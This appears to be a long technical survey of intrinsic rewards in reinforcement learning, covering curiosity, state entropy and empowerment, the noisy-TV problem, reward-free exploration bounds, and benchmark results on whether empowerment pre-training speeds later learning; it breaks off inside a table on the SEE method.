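The prediction error in random network distillation (RND) is small for states like those the agent has often seen. RND therefore works as a rough visit counter in worlds with too many states to count, as *HAC Explore* (2021) explains. An agent trained with both RND and the game's own reward beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge* without any demonstrations.

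Ensemble disagreement uses $K$ models that all learn from the agent's experience. If $\bar f$ is their average prediction, then

$$r=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|f_k(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\|^2.$$

The models disagree where they have little data. If an outcome is random but familiar, they should all converge on the same average prediction, so the reward disappears there too. Disagreement is a practical substitute for information gain, which measures how much a new observation changes the agent's model.

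Entropy methods don't need predictions. They reward rarely visited states, so that the agent spreads its visits as widely as possible. In a small world the reward can be $-\log_2 p(s)$, where $p(s)$ is the share of past visits that went to state $s$. Active Pre-Training (APT), the method in *Behavior From the Void* (2021), extends this idea to images. It turns each observation into a representation $z$, finds the $k$ most similar ones among earlier observations, and rewards the agent for being far from them:

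$$r=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\|z-z_j\|.$$

On the 5 by 5 board, an entropy-seeking agent would divide its time evenly among the 25 cells. An agent seeking information gain would try all 125 combinations of cell and action until it knew what each one did, and would then have no reason to prefer any action. An agent seeking two-step empowerment would move to the centre and stay there.

Nedergaard and Morales (2026), in *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity*, show that some curiosity rewards belong to one family. They require a reward to depend on the agent's information about the world and not on how the agent represents it. This requirement and some further conditions leave only rewards that depend on how rarely the agent visits a state, with visit counting and maximum entropy as special cases. Empowerment is outside the family because revisiting a state doesn't change how much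 the agent can do from it.

Mutual information is the uncertainty about the outcome minus the part that is due to noise. Entropy methods reward something like that uncertainty without subtracting the noise. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) studies a reward called surprise, $-\log \hat P(s'\mid s,a)$, where $\hat P$ is the agent's estimate of how likely the outcome was. The paper shows that once the agent has learned the true probabilities, its average surprise for an action is $H(S'\mid s,a)$. An agent that seeks surprise is then rewarded for the same noise that empowerment subtracts.

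### The noisy television

Suppose one room contains a television that shows random pictures. An agent rewarded for prediction error may stay and watch it forever, because no model can predict the next picture.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes this as confusing two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks with experience, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and remains however much data the agent collects. Prediction error contains both, but only the epistemic part shows that there is something to learn.

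ICM offers some protection if the television changes by itself, because the pictures give no clue to the agent's actions and the compressed state can ignore them. The protection fails if the agent holds the remote control, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out. A change of picture then reveals that the agent pressed the button. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this situation by adding a television to a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the maze's reward consistently.

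RND has the same weakness, even though its target network contains no randomness, because each new picture is a new input. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that RND failed in much the same way as raw prediction error when it received the television's pixels. An entropy method would also count every new picture as a rare state unless its representation left the television out. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested agents in a grid with a television in one room, where an agent using RND spent roughly two to four times as long as an agent pursuing a given goal. But the RND agent's success rate fell by only 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent, so a distraction need not ruin performance.

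An old remedy is to reward progress in prediction instead of error, since an agent can't make lasting progress on random pictures. But progress is hard to measure. In the *Curiosity-Critic* experiments, an agent rewarded for the improvement from a single update ended with a worse model, on average, than an agent exploring at random, because one update can reduce the error on a random picture by chance. The paper's method, which rewards cumulative improvement, reached a given level of accuracy more than 21,000 steps earlier.

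Empowerment needs no remedy for a television that changes by itself, because randomness that the agent can't affect adds nothing to it.

Adding a remote control to the television raises empowerment above zero, so the television still attracts the agent, but much less than it would under a surprise reward. The test environments in *CIG* (2026) let the agent decide when a random picture changes but not what appears next. With two equally likely pictures, waiting leaves the picture unchanged and pressing the button changes it half the time, so empowerment is 0.32 bits, as with the stiff door. With 1,000 pictures it is 0.99 bits, and it can never exceed 1 bit over one step because the agent has only two choices. The surprise reward for pressing the button with 1,000 pictures would be $\log_2 1000=9.97$ bits every time.

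A television could also trap an empowerment-seeking agent if its remote could call up any one of 1,000 still pictures. This would give the agent 9.97 bits of control in one step, more than twice what any cell of the 5 by 5 board offers at any horizon. The agent would stay in front of the screen even if the pictures were useless for later tasks. A curious agent would eventually learn what each button did and stop being rewarded for pressing it.

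### Places the agent has not tried

Curiosity draws an agent into unfamiliar places, whereas estimated empowerment can keep it out of them.

Gruaz and his co-authors use a simple learning rule that makes this easy to calculate. If the agent has tried an action $C$ times in state $s$, and $C_{s'}$ of those tries led to $s'$, its estimate in a world of $N$ states is

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{C_{s'}+1/N}{C+1}.$$

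Before the first try, every outcome has an estimated probability of $1/N$ whichever action the agent takes, so the actions seem to make no difference and estimated empowerment is zero. The table applies this rule to the centre of the 5 by 5 board, where the true one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits. Surprise and information gain are the rewards for trying one action once more.

| Earlier tries of each action | Surprise | Information gain | Estimated empowerment |
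|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.64 bits | 0.81 bits | 0 bits |
| 1 | 0.94 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.89 bits |
| 10 | 0.13 bits | 0.0005 bits | 2.02 bits |

The curiosity rewards fall as the agent becomes familiar with the centre, while estimated empowerment rises.

Gruaz and colleagues tested the consequences in simulated worlds of 100 states. Most had special rooms alongside ordinary rooms and corridors. A "sink" room was easy to enter and hard to leave, a "source" room had direct connections to many distant places, and a "stochastic" room often sent the agent in a random direction. Agents explored for 2,000 steps, and the researchers measured how many states each agent had found, how accurate its model was and how evenly it had spread its visits. Agents seeking empowerment did poorly on all three measures in every type of world. In worlds with all the special rooms, they usually got stuck in the sink.

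The researchers then gave the agents the true transition probabilities. The empowerment-seekers then spent most of their time in the source room, which offered the most control. They had been pursuing a sensible objective with bad estimates. Gruaz and his colleagues add that most earlier work assumed the agent already knew how its world behaved, and that researchers had intended empowerment for finding control, not for exploring. Surprise-seekers had a different problem because they spent much of their time in the stochastic room.

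One of the experiments resembles pre-training. After 2,000 steps without a task, each agent received the location of a goal and used its model to get there. Agents that had sought information gain were fastest. When the goal appeared unannounced and agents had to come across it, those seeking rarely visited states did best. A mixture of the two rewards was close to the best in both cases, across 135 types of world.

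Jung and his colleagues fixed the problem with an uncertainty bonus, which makes the agent partly curious. Schneider and his colleagues calculated empowerment in advance, which assumes that someone already has the knowledge the agent would otherwise have to get by exploring.

### Guarantees that come from coverage

Exploration without a task reward also has a mathematical theory. In its usual form, an agent first explores for a number of attempts without seeing any reward. An algorithm then receives a reward function and must compute a good policy from the recorded experience alone.

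*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that this is possible for any number of reward functions, including ones that someone chooses after seeing how earlier ones turned out. If an attempt lasts $L$ steps and the world has $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of attempts needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best total reward is at most about

$$\frac{L^5S^2A}{\varepsilon^2},$$

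ignoring constants, logarithms and lower-order terms. For the 5 by 5 board with eight-step attempts and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this comes to about 10 billion attempts. A real agent could explore the board in minutes, so the formula is useful as a guarantee for the worst case and not as a forecast.

Later algorithms explored more directly. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) rewards the agent in proportion to its uncertainty, and *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) aims to reduce the error in the estimated value of every policy under every reward. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the strictest version of the problem, in which the rewards may be unlimited in number and chosen by an adversary.

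Coverage matters so much because an adversary choosing the reward could put it in any reachable place the agent has neglected. An agent that explores only until it finds a well-connected spot, then waits there, leaves many such places. Having a lot of control in that spot doesn't help an algorithm that lacks data about the rest of the world.

However, these guarantees apply to the data that the exploring policy collects. Once the algorithm knows the reward, it computes a new policy and no longer uses the exploring one. The theorems therefore don't show that a curious policy is a better one to fine-tune. On the 5 by 5 board, a policy that wanders evenly over all the cells provides good data for finding a corner, but its behaviour would have to change a lot for it to go straight there.

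### The 2021 benchmark

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, made the first broad comparison under common rules. Their Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark has 12 tasks for three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. Each agent trained for up to 2 million steps without a task reward and then for 100,000 steps with one, starting from its pre-trained policy. The researchers divided eight methods into three families:

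- Knowledge methods reward prediction error or uncertainty (ICM, RND and Disagreement).
- Data methods reward varied states (APT and ProtoRL).
- Competence methods reward skills that an observer can tell apart (DIAYN, APS and SMM).

Knowledge and data methods did reasonably well, and competence methods came last. No competence method had the best average score on any of the 12 tasks. APT and ProtoRL led when agents received exact measurements of the body, while ICM led when they received images.

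Pre-training in general did worse than the researchers had hoped. The best methods reached 40–70% of the score of an agent that had trained on the task for 2 million steps. With exact measurements, an untrained policy was competitive with most pre-trained ones. In half of the 18 comparisons, longer pre-training either did not help or made the result worse.

The ranking of the families has since changed. CIC, a skill-discovery method, later set a high score on the benchmark, but *Behavior Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) notes that it did best when its reward came only from its entropy term, and therefore counts it as a data method. SD3, from *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025), fits the competence category better. It averaged 77% over the middle half of its results on the tests with exact measurements, clearly beating the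 pure exploration methods. But it also includes a reward for exploration, so its success supports combining skills with curiosity more than choosing skills over curiosity.

None of the eight original methods trained agents to seek states with high potential empowerment, so the poor 2021 results of the competence-based methods are stronger evidence against skill discovery than against empowerment pre-training.

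### Twenty-four rewards in one framework

The largest comparison so far, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), tested nine curiosity rewards, four entropy rewards and eleven competence rewards, including four versions of empowerment. Every agent used a form of Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a world model and trains policies on experience the model generates.

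A world model has to compress what the agent observes, and the experiments compared three ways of learning this compression. DreamerV3 reconstructs the current observation, NE-Dreamer predicts the compressed form of the next observation, and R2-Dreamer matches the compressed form of the current one. In all three, the intrinsic reward affected the world model only through the experience that the agent chose to collect.

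The first test measured how well an agent could do a task before practising it, using a task policy trained only in imagination. On 25 tasks from DeepMind Control, a standard set of simulated bodies, agents explored for a million steps with joint measurements as input, and many then matched an agent trained on the task reward. Craftax, a fast version of the game Crafter, was much harder. The best exploring agent there was rewarded for plain prediction error, the simplest of the 24 rewards. After 5 million steps of exploring from images, it reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task.

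Curiosity was the strongest family in both environments. Many entropy and competence methods that had beaten random exploration on DeepMind Control were no better than random in Craftax. Competence methods also did much worse than the others when a walking robot had to transfer what it had learned from images to new tasks. Keller and his colleagues suspect that the mutual information estimators are the cause, because they scale poorly to complex observations. In Craftax, competence methods did better with the two versions of Dreamer that don't reconstruct the image.

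The researchers also ranked all 24 methods in six settings, giving 100 points for first place and 0 for last. They then averaged the best four methods from each family, using whichever version of Dreamer suited that family:

| Family | Methods | Average of the best four |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 9 | 83 |
| Entropy | 4 | 65 |
| Competence | 11 | 53 |

If anything, this procedure favours competence, which had eleven methods from which to pick its best four. Entropy had only four to begin with.

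However, a method's family is a poor predictor of its performance. When agents could practise a new task, ProtoRL, an entropy method, outscored training from scratch by an average of 25.8% of a fully trained agent's score. The researchers' version of APT, also an entropy method, averaged 1.7% below training from scratch on the same scale. In a simulated kitchen, RND enabled a robot arm to open the microwave every time, but none of the 24 methods enabled it to open the hinged cabinet.

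The most striking result came from Craftax. After 500,000 steps of practice, an agent pre-trained with the curiosity method *Never Give Up* (NGU) scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The fresh agent would have needed about 3.11 million steps to catch up. NGU multiplies two measures of novelty. One is high if a state differs from others in the same attempt, and the other, an RND reward, is high if the state is unusual over the agent's whole life.

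This saving doesn't include the 5 million steps of pre-training. For a single task, the pre-trained agent used 5.5 million steps in total, which is more than the fresh agent would have needed. If a second task brought the same benefit, the pre-trained agent would use 6 million steps across both tasks and the fresh agent 6.22 million, so pre-training would slightly reduce the total. The pre-trained agent also kept its stored experience, including the task rewards it had come across. Those rewards hadn't influenced how it explored, but they helped it learn the task afterwards.

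This may be only limited evidence against empowerment pre-training, because Keller and colleagues kept each agent's world model and stored experience but discarded its exploration policy, and began the practice phase with a new task policy. They did this to measure the quality of the experience separately from the quality of the policy. Competence methods also lost their skills, since the new task policy could not use them. An agent that finds a place where it has a lot of control and stays there will collect repetitive experience, which is bad for a world model, but its policy might still be a useful starting point. Schneider and colleagues instead keep the policy.

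The four versions of empowerment were also limited to one step, a horizon that can be too short to tell states apart. The version closest to potential empowerment adapts the Gaussian channel of Zhao, Lu and colleagues, who had used 64 steps for their hopping robot. The comparison did not include SEE, which estimates empowerment over longer horizons.

The results are therefore good evidence that curiosity collects better data for a world model than skill discovery or one-step empowerment does. They provide little evidence about whether a policy trained to seek long-term control is a good starting point for fine-tuning. They also provide little evidence about the effect of noise, since the physics in DeepMind Control is deterministic and the environments contain nothing like a television showing random images.

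Keeping a policy doesn't always help. In Craftax, the researchers found that an agent adapted worse if its task policy had first trained for longer in imagination, but the same kind of extra training improved the walking robot both before and after practice. They suggest that the world model in Craftax was accurate only in familiar situations, so the policy became committed to behaviour that worked there. A policy that has learned to seek control could become similarly committed, though this experiment tested only task policies.

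### Goals that the agent sets itself

A further alternative is to let the agent invent tasks and practise them. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, pre-trains an agent this way and, like Schneider and his colleagues, keeps the policy. The method, ULEE, repeats four steps in a large collection of small grid worlds:

1. A search policy explores a world and looks for goals that the main policy would find difficult.
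2. A network predicts how often the main policy would fail to reach each goal after it had had some attempts to practise.
3. The program picks a goal at random from those with a predicted failure rate between 10% and 90%.
4. The main policy makes a series of attempts at the goal and learns to use what happened in earlier attempts to do better in later ones.

The agent therefore trains on goals that are neither hopeless nor already easy. Curiosity steers exploration in a similar way, but here the agent also has to learn to reach the goal reliably. The main policy doesn't receive a description of the goal, so it has to discover by trial and error what earns a reward, as it will on a real task.

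Pappalardo tested the policy on worlds with new goals and new rules about how objects interact. Within 20 attempts, the policy reached more than twice as many goals as either random behaviour or a policy pre-trained with DIAYN. It also stayed ahead during fine-tuning of up to a billion steps, whereas DIAYN's small advantage over training from scratch soon disappeared. It still failed at the hardest tasks. On two of the three sets of worlds, it earned no reward on 60% of tasks, even after 30 attempts.

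ULEE still depends on a designer to decide what counts as a goal. In one version, the agent had to produce a certain number of each type of object. In the other, it had to reproduce an exact arrangement of the grid, including its own position. When Pappalardo moved the agents to a different set of puzzles, the version that counted objects scored 0.75 on a door-unlocking task, and the version that used exact arrangements scored 0.02. In a large empty room, where the agent only had to reach a location, the exact-arrangement version did better on average, scoring 0.47 against 0.17, though the results varied widely between runs.

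## Does empowerment pre-training speed up later learning?

The most direct evidence comes from Schneider and his colleagues, who pre-trained agents on empowerment in a grid and then gave them goals to reach. With simple learning algorithms, pre-trained agents learned their goals faster than agents that started from scratch. Pre-training also helped one of the two more advanced algorithms, but gave no clear gain with the other. Other researchers have added empowerment to a task reward instead of pre-training on it, and their agents often, but not always, learned faster.

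### The grid experiments

The agents could move in four directions or wait. Each task was a goal cell with a reward of 1, and each attempt lasted 32 steps.In their main comparison, Schneider and his colleagues used discounted empowerment as the pre-training reward, to avoid the nearly flat map that a 32-step horizon produces:

$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s)=\sum_{k=0}^{H}\lambda^{k}\,\mathcal{E}_{k+1}(s).$$

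Here $\mathcal{E}_{k+1}$ is empowerment over $k+1$ steps, $H$ is the length of an attempt, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight on longer horizons. With the researchers' settings of $\lambda=0.95$ and $H=32$, the longest horizon has about a fifth of the weight of the shortest.

On the 5 by 5 board, eight-step empowerment is the same in every cell, but discounted empowerment with these settings is 72.3 in the centre and 68.4 in a corner. The difference comes entirely from horizons of one to seven steps, because longer horizons add the same amount to every cell.

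An agent that always waited in the most empowered cell would never find a goal anywhere else. To prevent this, the researchers penalised overly predictable policies in both phases, so agents kept acting partly at random.

They tested four algorithms:

- REINFORCE waits until the end of an attempt, then makes actions more likely if high rewards followed them.
- Actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward, so the agent can learn from individual steps.
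- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an actor-critic method that also limits how much the policy can change in one update.
- A deep Q-network (DQN) has no separate policy. It estimates the value of each action and usually picks the best.

The REINFORCE and actor-critic agents received only their own position. The researchers fine-tuned each pre-trained agent separately on every possible goal. With five random seeds, this came to 835 runs per algorithm, which implies 167 goal cells. The PPO and DQN agents received colour images showing both the agent and the goal. The goal changed at random between attempts, so these agents had to learn to reach any goal they saw rather than one fixed cell.

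### Results by algorithm

| Algorithm | Task | Effect of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | One fixed goal | Clearly faster learning |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | One fixed goal | Faster, by at least as much |
| Actor-critic | One fixed goal | Faster, by a smaller margin |
| PPO | Random goals, from images | No clear difference |
| DQN | Random goals, from images | Faster, with better final performance |

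Schneider and his colleagues present these results as learning curves, without stating how many steps pre-training saved. Their text reports faster learning and a better final result for DQN, but the caption to the curves calls the differences for both PPO and DQN "comparatively minor".

Performance was about the same when the researchers gave PPO's critic new random weights before fine-tuning and kept only the pre-trained policy. They tested this because the critic otherwise begins fine-tuning with estimates of future empowerment instead of future task reward, which might have been the problem.

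The DQN result is harder to explain, because a DQN agent chooses actions directly from its value estimates, and after pre-training these all estimate the wrong quantity. The agent may have benefited from learning to interpret the images, in which case another pre-training reward might have worked just as well. But PPO also learned from images and showed no clear gain, so this can't be the whole explanation.

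### Seeking control or just spreading out

The researchers also used REINFORCE to compare a capacity-maximising policy, which seeks out cells with high empowerment, with a capacity-achieving one, which only makes the best use of its current cell. To pre-train the capacity-achieving policy, they used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to calculate the best distribution of actions for each cell, then trained a network to imitate it.

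Both kinds of policy learned new goals faster than an agent starting from scratch, and the capacity-maximising one was fastest. This supports training agents to seek control, but the other policy's success suggests that part of the gain has a simpler cause. Over one step in open space, all five actions lead to different cells, so a capacity-achieving policy picks among them uniformly at random. It differs from a uniformly random policy only near walls, where it wastes fewer moves.

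The result also fits poorly with the paper's theoretical argument, which is about how close a starting policy is to the policies an agent might later need. That argument favours the capacity-achieving policy, which did worse in the experiment.

The benefit shrank when the researchers shortened the horizon, and performance also fell when the horizon was too long. Discounted empowerment did best, and its results hardly depended on $\lambda$, so it is more convenient than a fixed horizon, which designers would have to tune for each environment.

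In a final experiment, the agent had a 20% chance of slipping to the left or right of its intended direction. REINFORCE agents pre-trained on five-step empowerment again learned faster than agents without pre-training. The researchers didn't repeat this test with the other algorithms or with discounted empowerment, so it shows only that pre-training can still help when there is some noise.

### Does pre-training work by reducing variance?

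Schneider and his colleagues suggest that pre-training has an effect similar to variance reduction. REINFORCE changes the weights $\theta$ of its policy network in proportion to

$$\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big(G_t-b(s_t)\big),$$

where $G_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ onwards. In the plain version, the baseline $b$ is zero. An agent's rewards depend partly on luck, so these updates vary a lot from one attempt to the next. Subtracting a baseline, usually an estimate of the reward the agent should expect, makes them less noisy. Actor-critic methods and PPO reduce the noise further. If pre-training does the same job, it should help most where the algorithm does least to reduce noise itself.

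The results for REINFORCE, actor-critic and PPO fit this pattern, but two others don't. Adding a baseline to REINFORCE should have reduced the benefit of pre-training, but the benefit stayed at least as large. The researchers say DQN also has methods for keeping its estimates stable, yet pre-training improved even its final performance. PPO and DQN also had a different task and different inputs from the other algorithms, so the smaller gains could come from the task instead of the algorithm. A more direct test would measure how much the updates vary with and without pre-training, but the researchers don't report this.

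A simpler explanation is that pre-trained agents find the goal more often at the start. Suppose an untrained agent reaches the goal in 1% of attempts and learns from batches of 32 attempts. About 73% of its batches will contain no successes, so it will learn nothing about the goal from them. If pre-training raises the success rate to 10%, only about 3% of batches will contain no successes. The learning signal would then be much more reliable, but only because the agent began with more useful behaviour. This would also explain why a baseline doesn't replace pre-training, since subtracting an expected reward can't help an agent find a goal it has never reached.

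### The cost, and the missing comparisons

The REINFORCE and actor-critic agents pre-trained for 16 million steps and then fine-tuned for another 16 million. Pre-training could not have saved experience on a single goal, because an agent that started from scratch could have spent all 32 million steps on the task. But each pre-trained agent was the starting point for 167 goals, so pre-training took about 96,000 steps per goal. It saves experience overall if it shortens the learning of each goal by more than that.

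The experiments also gave every cell equal weight as a goal, which favours agents that start by heading for a central, well-connected place.

Schneider and his colleagues compared empowerment pre-training with no pre-training, with the capacity-achieving policy and across different horizons, but not with any other pre-training objective, such as curiosity, state entropy or skill discovery. Keller and colleagues compared 24 intrinsic rewards, but they discarded the exploration policy before the task began. It is therefore unclear whether empowerment is a better starting point than a reward that is easier to compute. A useful control in this grid would be a reward for being close to all the other cells on average, which is roughly what empowerment measures there.

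It is also unclear whether the results apply to larger problems. The method needs the exact empowerment of every state, which is practical only in small worlds. Ji and colleagues point out in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that most earlier research on empowerment also used environments small enough to tabulate. Schneider and colleagues expect pre-training to help more in complex environments, where exploration is harder. That's plausible, but complex environments usually call for algorithms like PPO, for which they found no clear gain.

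### Adding empowerment to the task reward

Several researchers have skipped pre-training and instead given agents a bonus for empowerment while they learned a task. Their experiments show whether empowerment helps during learning. That is relevant to whether pre-training speeds up later learning but doesn't settle it, because a bonus can influence the agent throughout training, for better or worse, while pre-training affects only where the agent starts.

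Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, trained agents to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(\alpha R(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\frac{p(a_t\mid s_{t+1},s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big)\Big].$$

The first term is the task reward. The second is high when an observer could work out the agent's action from its result, and its average is the one-step mutual information between action and result. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how much each term counts. The researchers proved that this problem has a unique set of optimal values and that an iterative algorithm converges to them.

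They built two versions for simulated robots. The empowered actor-critic (EAC) maximises the formula directly. The other, actor-critic with intrinsic empowerment (ACIE), uses a separate policy to estimate each state's empowerment. It then adds this estimate to the task reward in a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC).

In experiments with ten random seeds each, both versions learned faster at first on three pendulum tasks. EAC also learned faster early on with the four-legged Ant, and ACIE improved on SAC with a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. But neither version was consistently better than SAC. Leibfried and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the two rewards, since a task can require an agent to go where it has little control. In their grid example, the goal is in the lower left but the most empowered cells are in the upper right, so a large $\beta$ pulls the agent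 away from the goal.

Pre-training avoids a permanent conflict of this kind because the empowerment reward is gone by the time the agent learns the task. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, questioned whether empowerment as a bonus was worth the computation it required. The reviewer suggested that transfer between several tasks, starting from an already empowered agent, might be a better argument for using it. The published paper mentions this as a possible research direction, six years before Schneider and his colleagues tested it.

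### When rewards are rare

A bonus can help most when an agent rarely encounters the task reward. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, trained agents in small grid worlds with a single reward at the end. Their empowerment agent had two networks that predicted its next observation, only one of which received the agent's action as input. The agent's bonus was the difference between the two networks' errors, so it was high where including the action improved the prediction. A curious agent got a bonus for observations that were hard to compress. Both agents used A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, which the researchers also tested without a bonus.

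The table gives the average number of steps, over ten runs, before an agent solved the task reliably:

| Environment | No bonus | Curiosity | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms joined by doors | 6.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| A locked door and a key | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| A key behind one door, a ball behind another | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

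In the three rooms, the empowerment bonus made learning ten times faster and the curiosity bonus twenty times faster. The averages count a run that never succeeded as taking 10 million steps, so the true ratios could be larger. In the second environment, none of the differences was statistically significant. When Massari and colleagues removed one unusually slow run for each agent, the curiosity bonus made learning significantly faster than both alternatives, but empowerment still gave no significant benefit.

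Empowerment did best only in the third environment, where it saved about 16% compared with no bonus. The $p$-value was 0.041, but the researchers chose the direction of the one-sided test after looking at the learning curves, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. They also tuned the settings by hand for each environment, and their bonus matches empowerment only under several assumptions. The results suggest that an empowerment-like bonus can help a lot when exploration is hard, but not that it is generally better than curiosity.

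### Control over the right object

A robot arm can earn an empowerment reward just by moving itself, because its actions reliably change its own position. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards*, therefore counted only the agent's influence on the objects around it. Early in training, however, a robot that acts at random rarely touches anything, so its estimated control over the objects is close to zero everywhere. The researchers began with a curiosity reward and switched to empowerment once the prediction error for the objects showed that the robot was moving them.

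In simulation, two kinds of robot had to learn to lift objects, with a reward only for success. Ordinary PPO learned almost nothing in the three tasks where the researchers tested it. In all four lifting tasks, the combined method learned faster than PPO with either the ICM or the Disagreement curiosity reward. Its advantage was largest for a cylinder and a sphere, which roll away easily. Only the combined method learned to pick up the cylinder directly from above, whereas robots trained with ICM knocked it over first.

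The combined method also begins with ICM's prediction-error reward, so its improvement over ICM probably comes from the switch to empowerment. But the robots still needed the prediction-error reward to find something to control.

Dai and colleagues also compared their method with Hindsight Experience Replay (HER), which learns from failed attempts by treating the outcome of each as the intended goal. The robot had to move an object to a target that was on the table half the time and in the air the other half. HER improved much faster at first but levelled off at a success rate of about 50%, because it learned only to push the object along the table. The empowerment method was slower, but in three of its ten runs the robot learned to lift the object and succeeded almost every time, so comparing only early learning speed would have been misleading.

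Choosing what to control also matters when an agent can use tools. Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi studied this in *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had to move a can to a waste bin in a 10 by 10 grid. It could push the can itself or fetch a picker, a tool that grips the can and makes it easier to steer. The agent lost 1 point for every step until the can was in the bin. The researchers compared a bonus for empowerment over the whole state with a bonus for *object empowerment*, which counts only the positions where the agent can put the can by using the tool.

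| Agent | Average episodes to learn the task |
|---|---|
| A2C, no bonus | 37,438 |
| A2C with five-step empowerment over everything | 31,003 |
| A2C with six-step object empowerment | 28,841 |

The general bonus reduced learning time by 17% and object empowerment by 23%. The agent with the general bonus picked up the tool and the can sooner, but Rasheed and colleagues think it then lost time because the bin was where general empowerment was low.

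Object empowerment worked only because the horizon was long enough. Over one step, the agent can affect the can only from right beside it, so the bonus would draw the agent straight to the can without the tool. Over six steps, object empowerment is 4.3 bits beside the picker and 3.6 bits beside the can, because an agent at the picker has time to fetch the tool and use it. The bonus therefore leads the agent to the tool first.

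In a second grid, agents began with either the picker or a broom, which can push the can but not hold it. Object empowerment reduced learning time by 25% with the picker, from 15,555 episodes to 11,672, and by 29% with the broom, from 52,872 to 37,658. Even without the bonus, agents with the picker learned more than twice as fast as agents with the broom and the bonus.

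## What do empowerment-seeking agents do in large environments?

Schneider and his colleagues could calculate the empowerment of every cell in their grid before training began. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues trained agents to seek potential empowerment in a survival game and three simulated robot environments, all far too large for that calculation. The robots moved to places where they had more options, and the agents in the game collected materials, made tools and built shelters. The researchers did not then give these agents a task to learn, so the experiments do not show whether this training helps agents learn tasks later.

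### How SEE works

Their algorithm, SEE (Skills Estimate Empowerment), trains two policies at the same time. A skill policy learns distinguishable behaviours from many starting points, and a seeking policy learns to reach the starting points from which those behaviours work best. Training repeats these steps:

1. The seeking policy acts for 100 steps and reaches some state $s_0$.
2. The program draws a random skill code $z$, and the skill policy acts under that code for the rest of the episode, which is up to 300 steps for the robots and 900 in the game.
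3. A classifier learns to identify the code from $s_0$ and a later state $s_+$.
4. The skill policy learns to reach states that make its code easier to identify.
5. The seeking policy learns to reach states from which the skills earn high rewards on average.

The classifier comes from CSF, the skill-discovery method that learns a map $\phi$ of the states. It scores how well a journey across the map fits a code:

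$$f(s_0,s_+,z)=\frac{1}{\tau}\,z^{\top}\big(\phi(s_+)-\phi(s_0)\big),$$

where $\tau$ is a constant, set to 0.1. CSF compares consecutive states. SEE compares states that are on average about 100 steps apart for the robots and 20 in the game, so a skill must have a lasting effect.

When the skill policy reaches a new state $s'$, its reward is

$$r=f(s_0,s',z)-\lambda\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f(s_0,s',z_k)}\Big).$$

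The sum covers the agent's own code and 1,023 random ones. If $\lambda=1$, the reward is high only when the new state fits the agent's code better than it fits most others, and it can't exceed $\log_2 1024=10$ bits. The value of a skill, $V(s_0,z)$, is the average of this reward over the skill's run, with later steps discounted. Averaging over all codes gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[V(s_0,z)\big]\ \le\ \mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s_0)\ \le\ \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0).$$

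The first inequality holds for the same reason that the imperfect decoder gave a bound in the stiff door example. The second holds because potential empowerment is a maximum. SEE estimates the left-hand side by drawing eight codes and uses the estimate as the seeking policy's reward.

With $\lambda=0$ the reward no longer gives a bound, but it encourages the agent to explore, which is why CSF leaves out the second term. SEE keeps $\lambda$ at 0 for the first 30% of training, raises it steadily over the next 50%, and holds it at 1 for the last 20%. The seeking policy is therefore not maximising a strict lower bound on empowerment for most of training.

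Ji and colleagues also adapt a result from VIC to prove that steps 3 and 4 never lower the effective empowerment of a starting state if the classifier is always perfect. A perfect classifier makes the bound equal to the true mutual information. Improving the policy against that classifier can only raise the bound. Refitting the classifier then makes the bound equal to the new mutual information, which is at least as high as the raised bound. Real classifiers are never perfect, so practical training has no such guarantee.

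### Robots that look for options

The researchers chose the controlled variables, the parts of the state over which SEE measures empowerment, separately for each robot environment:

| Environment | Controlled variables | Training steps | Seeking policy | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 measurements of a four-legged robot and a ball | 500 million | Walks from a corner to the central area and stays there | Spread out across the arena |
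| AntSoccer | The ball's position | 500 million | Walks to the ball | Kick and dribble the ball in different directions |
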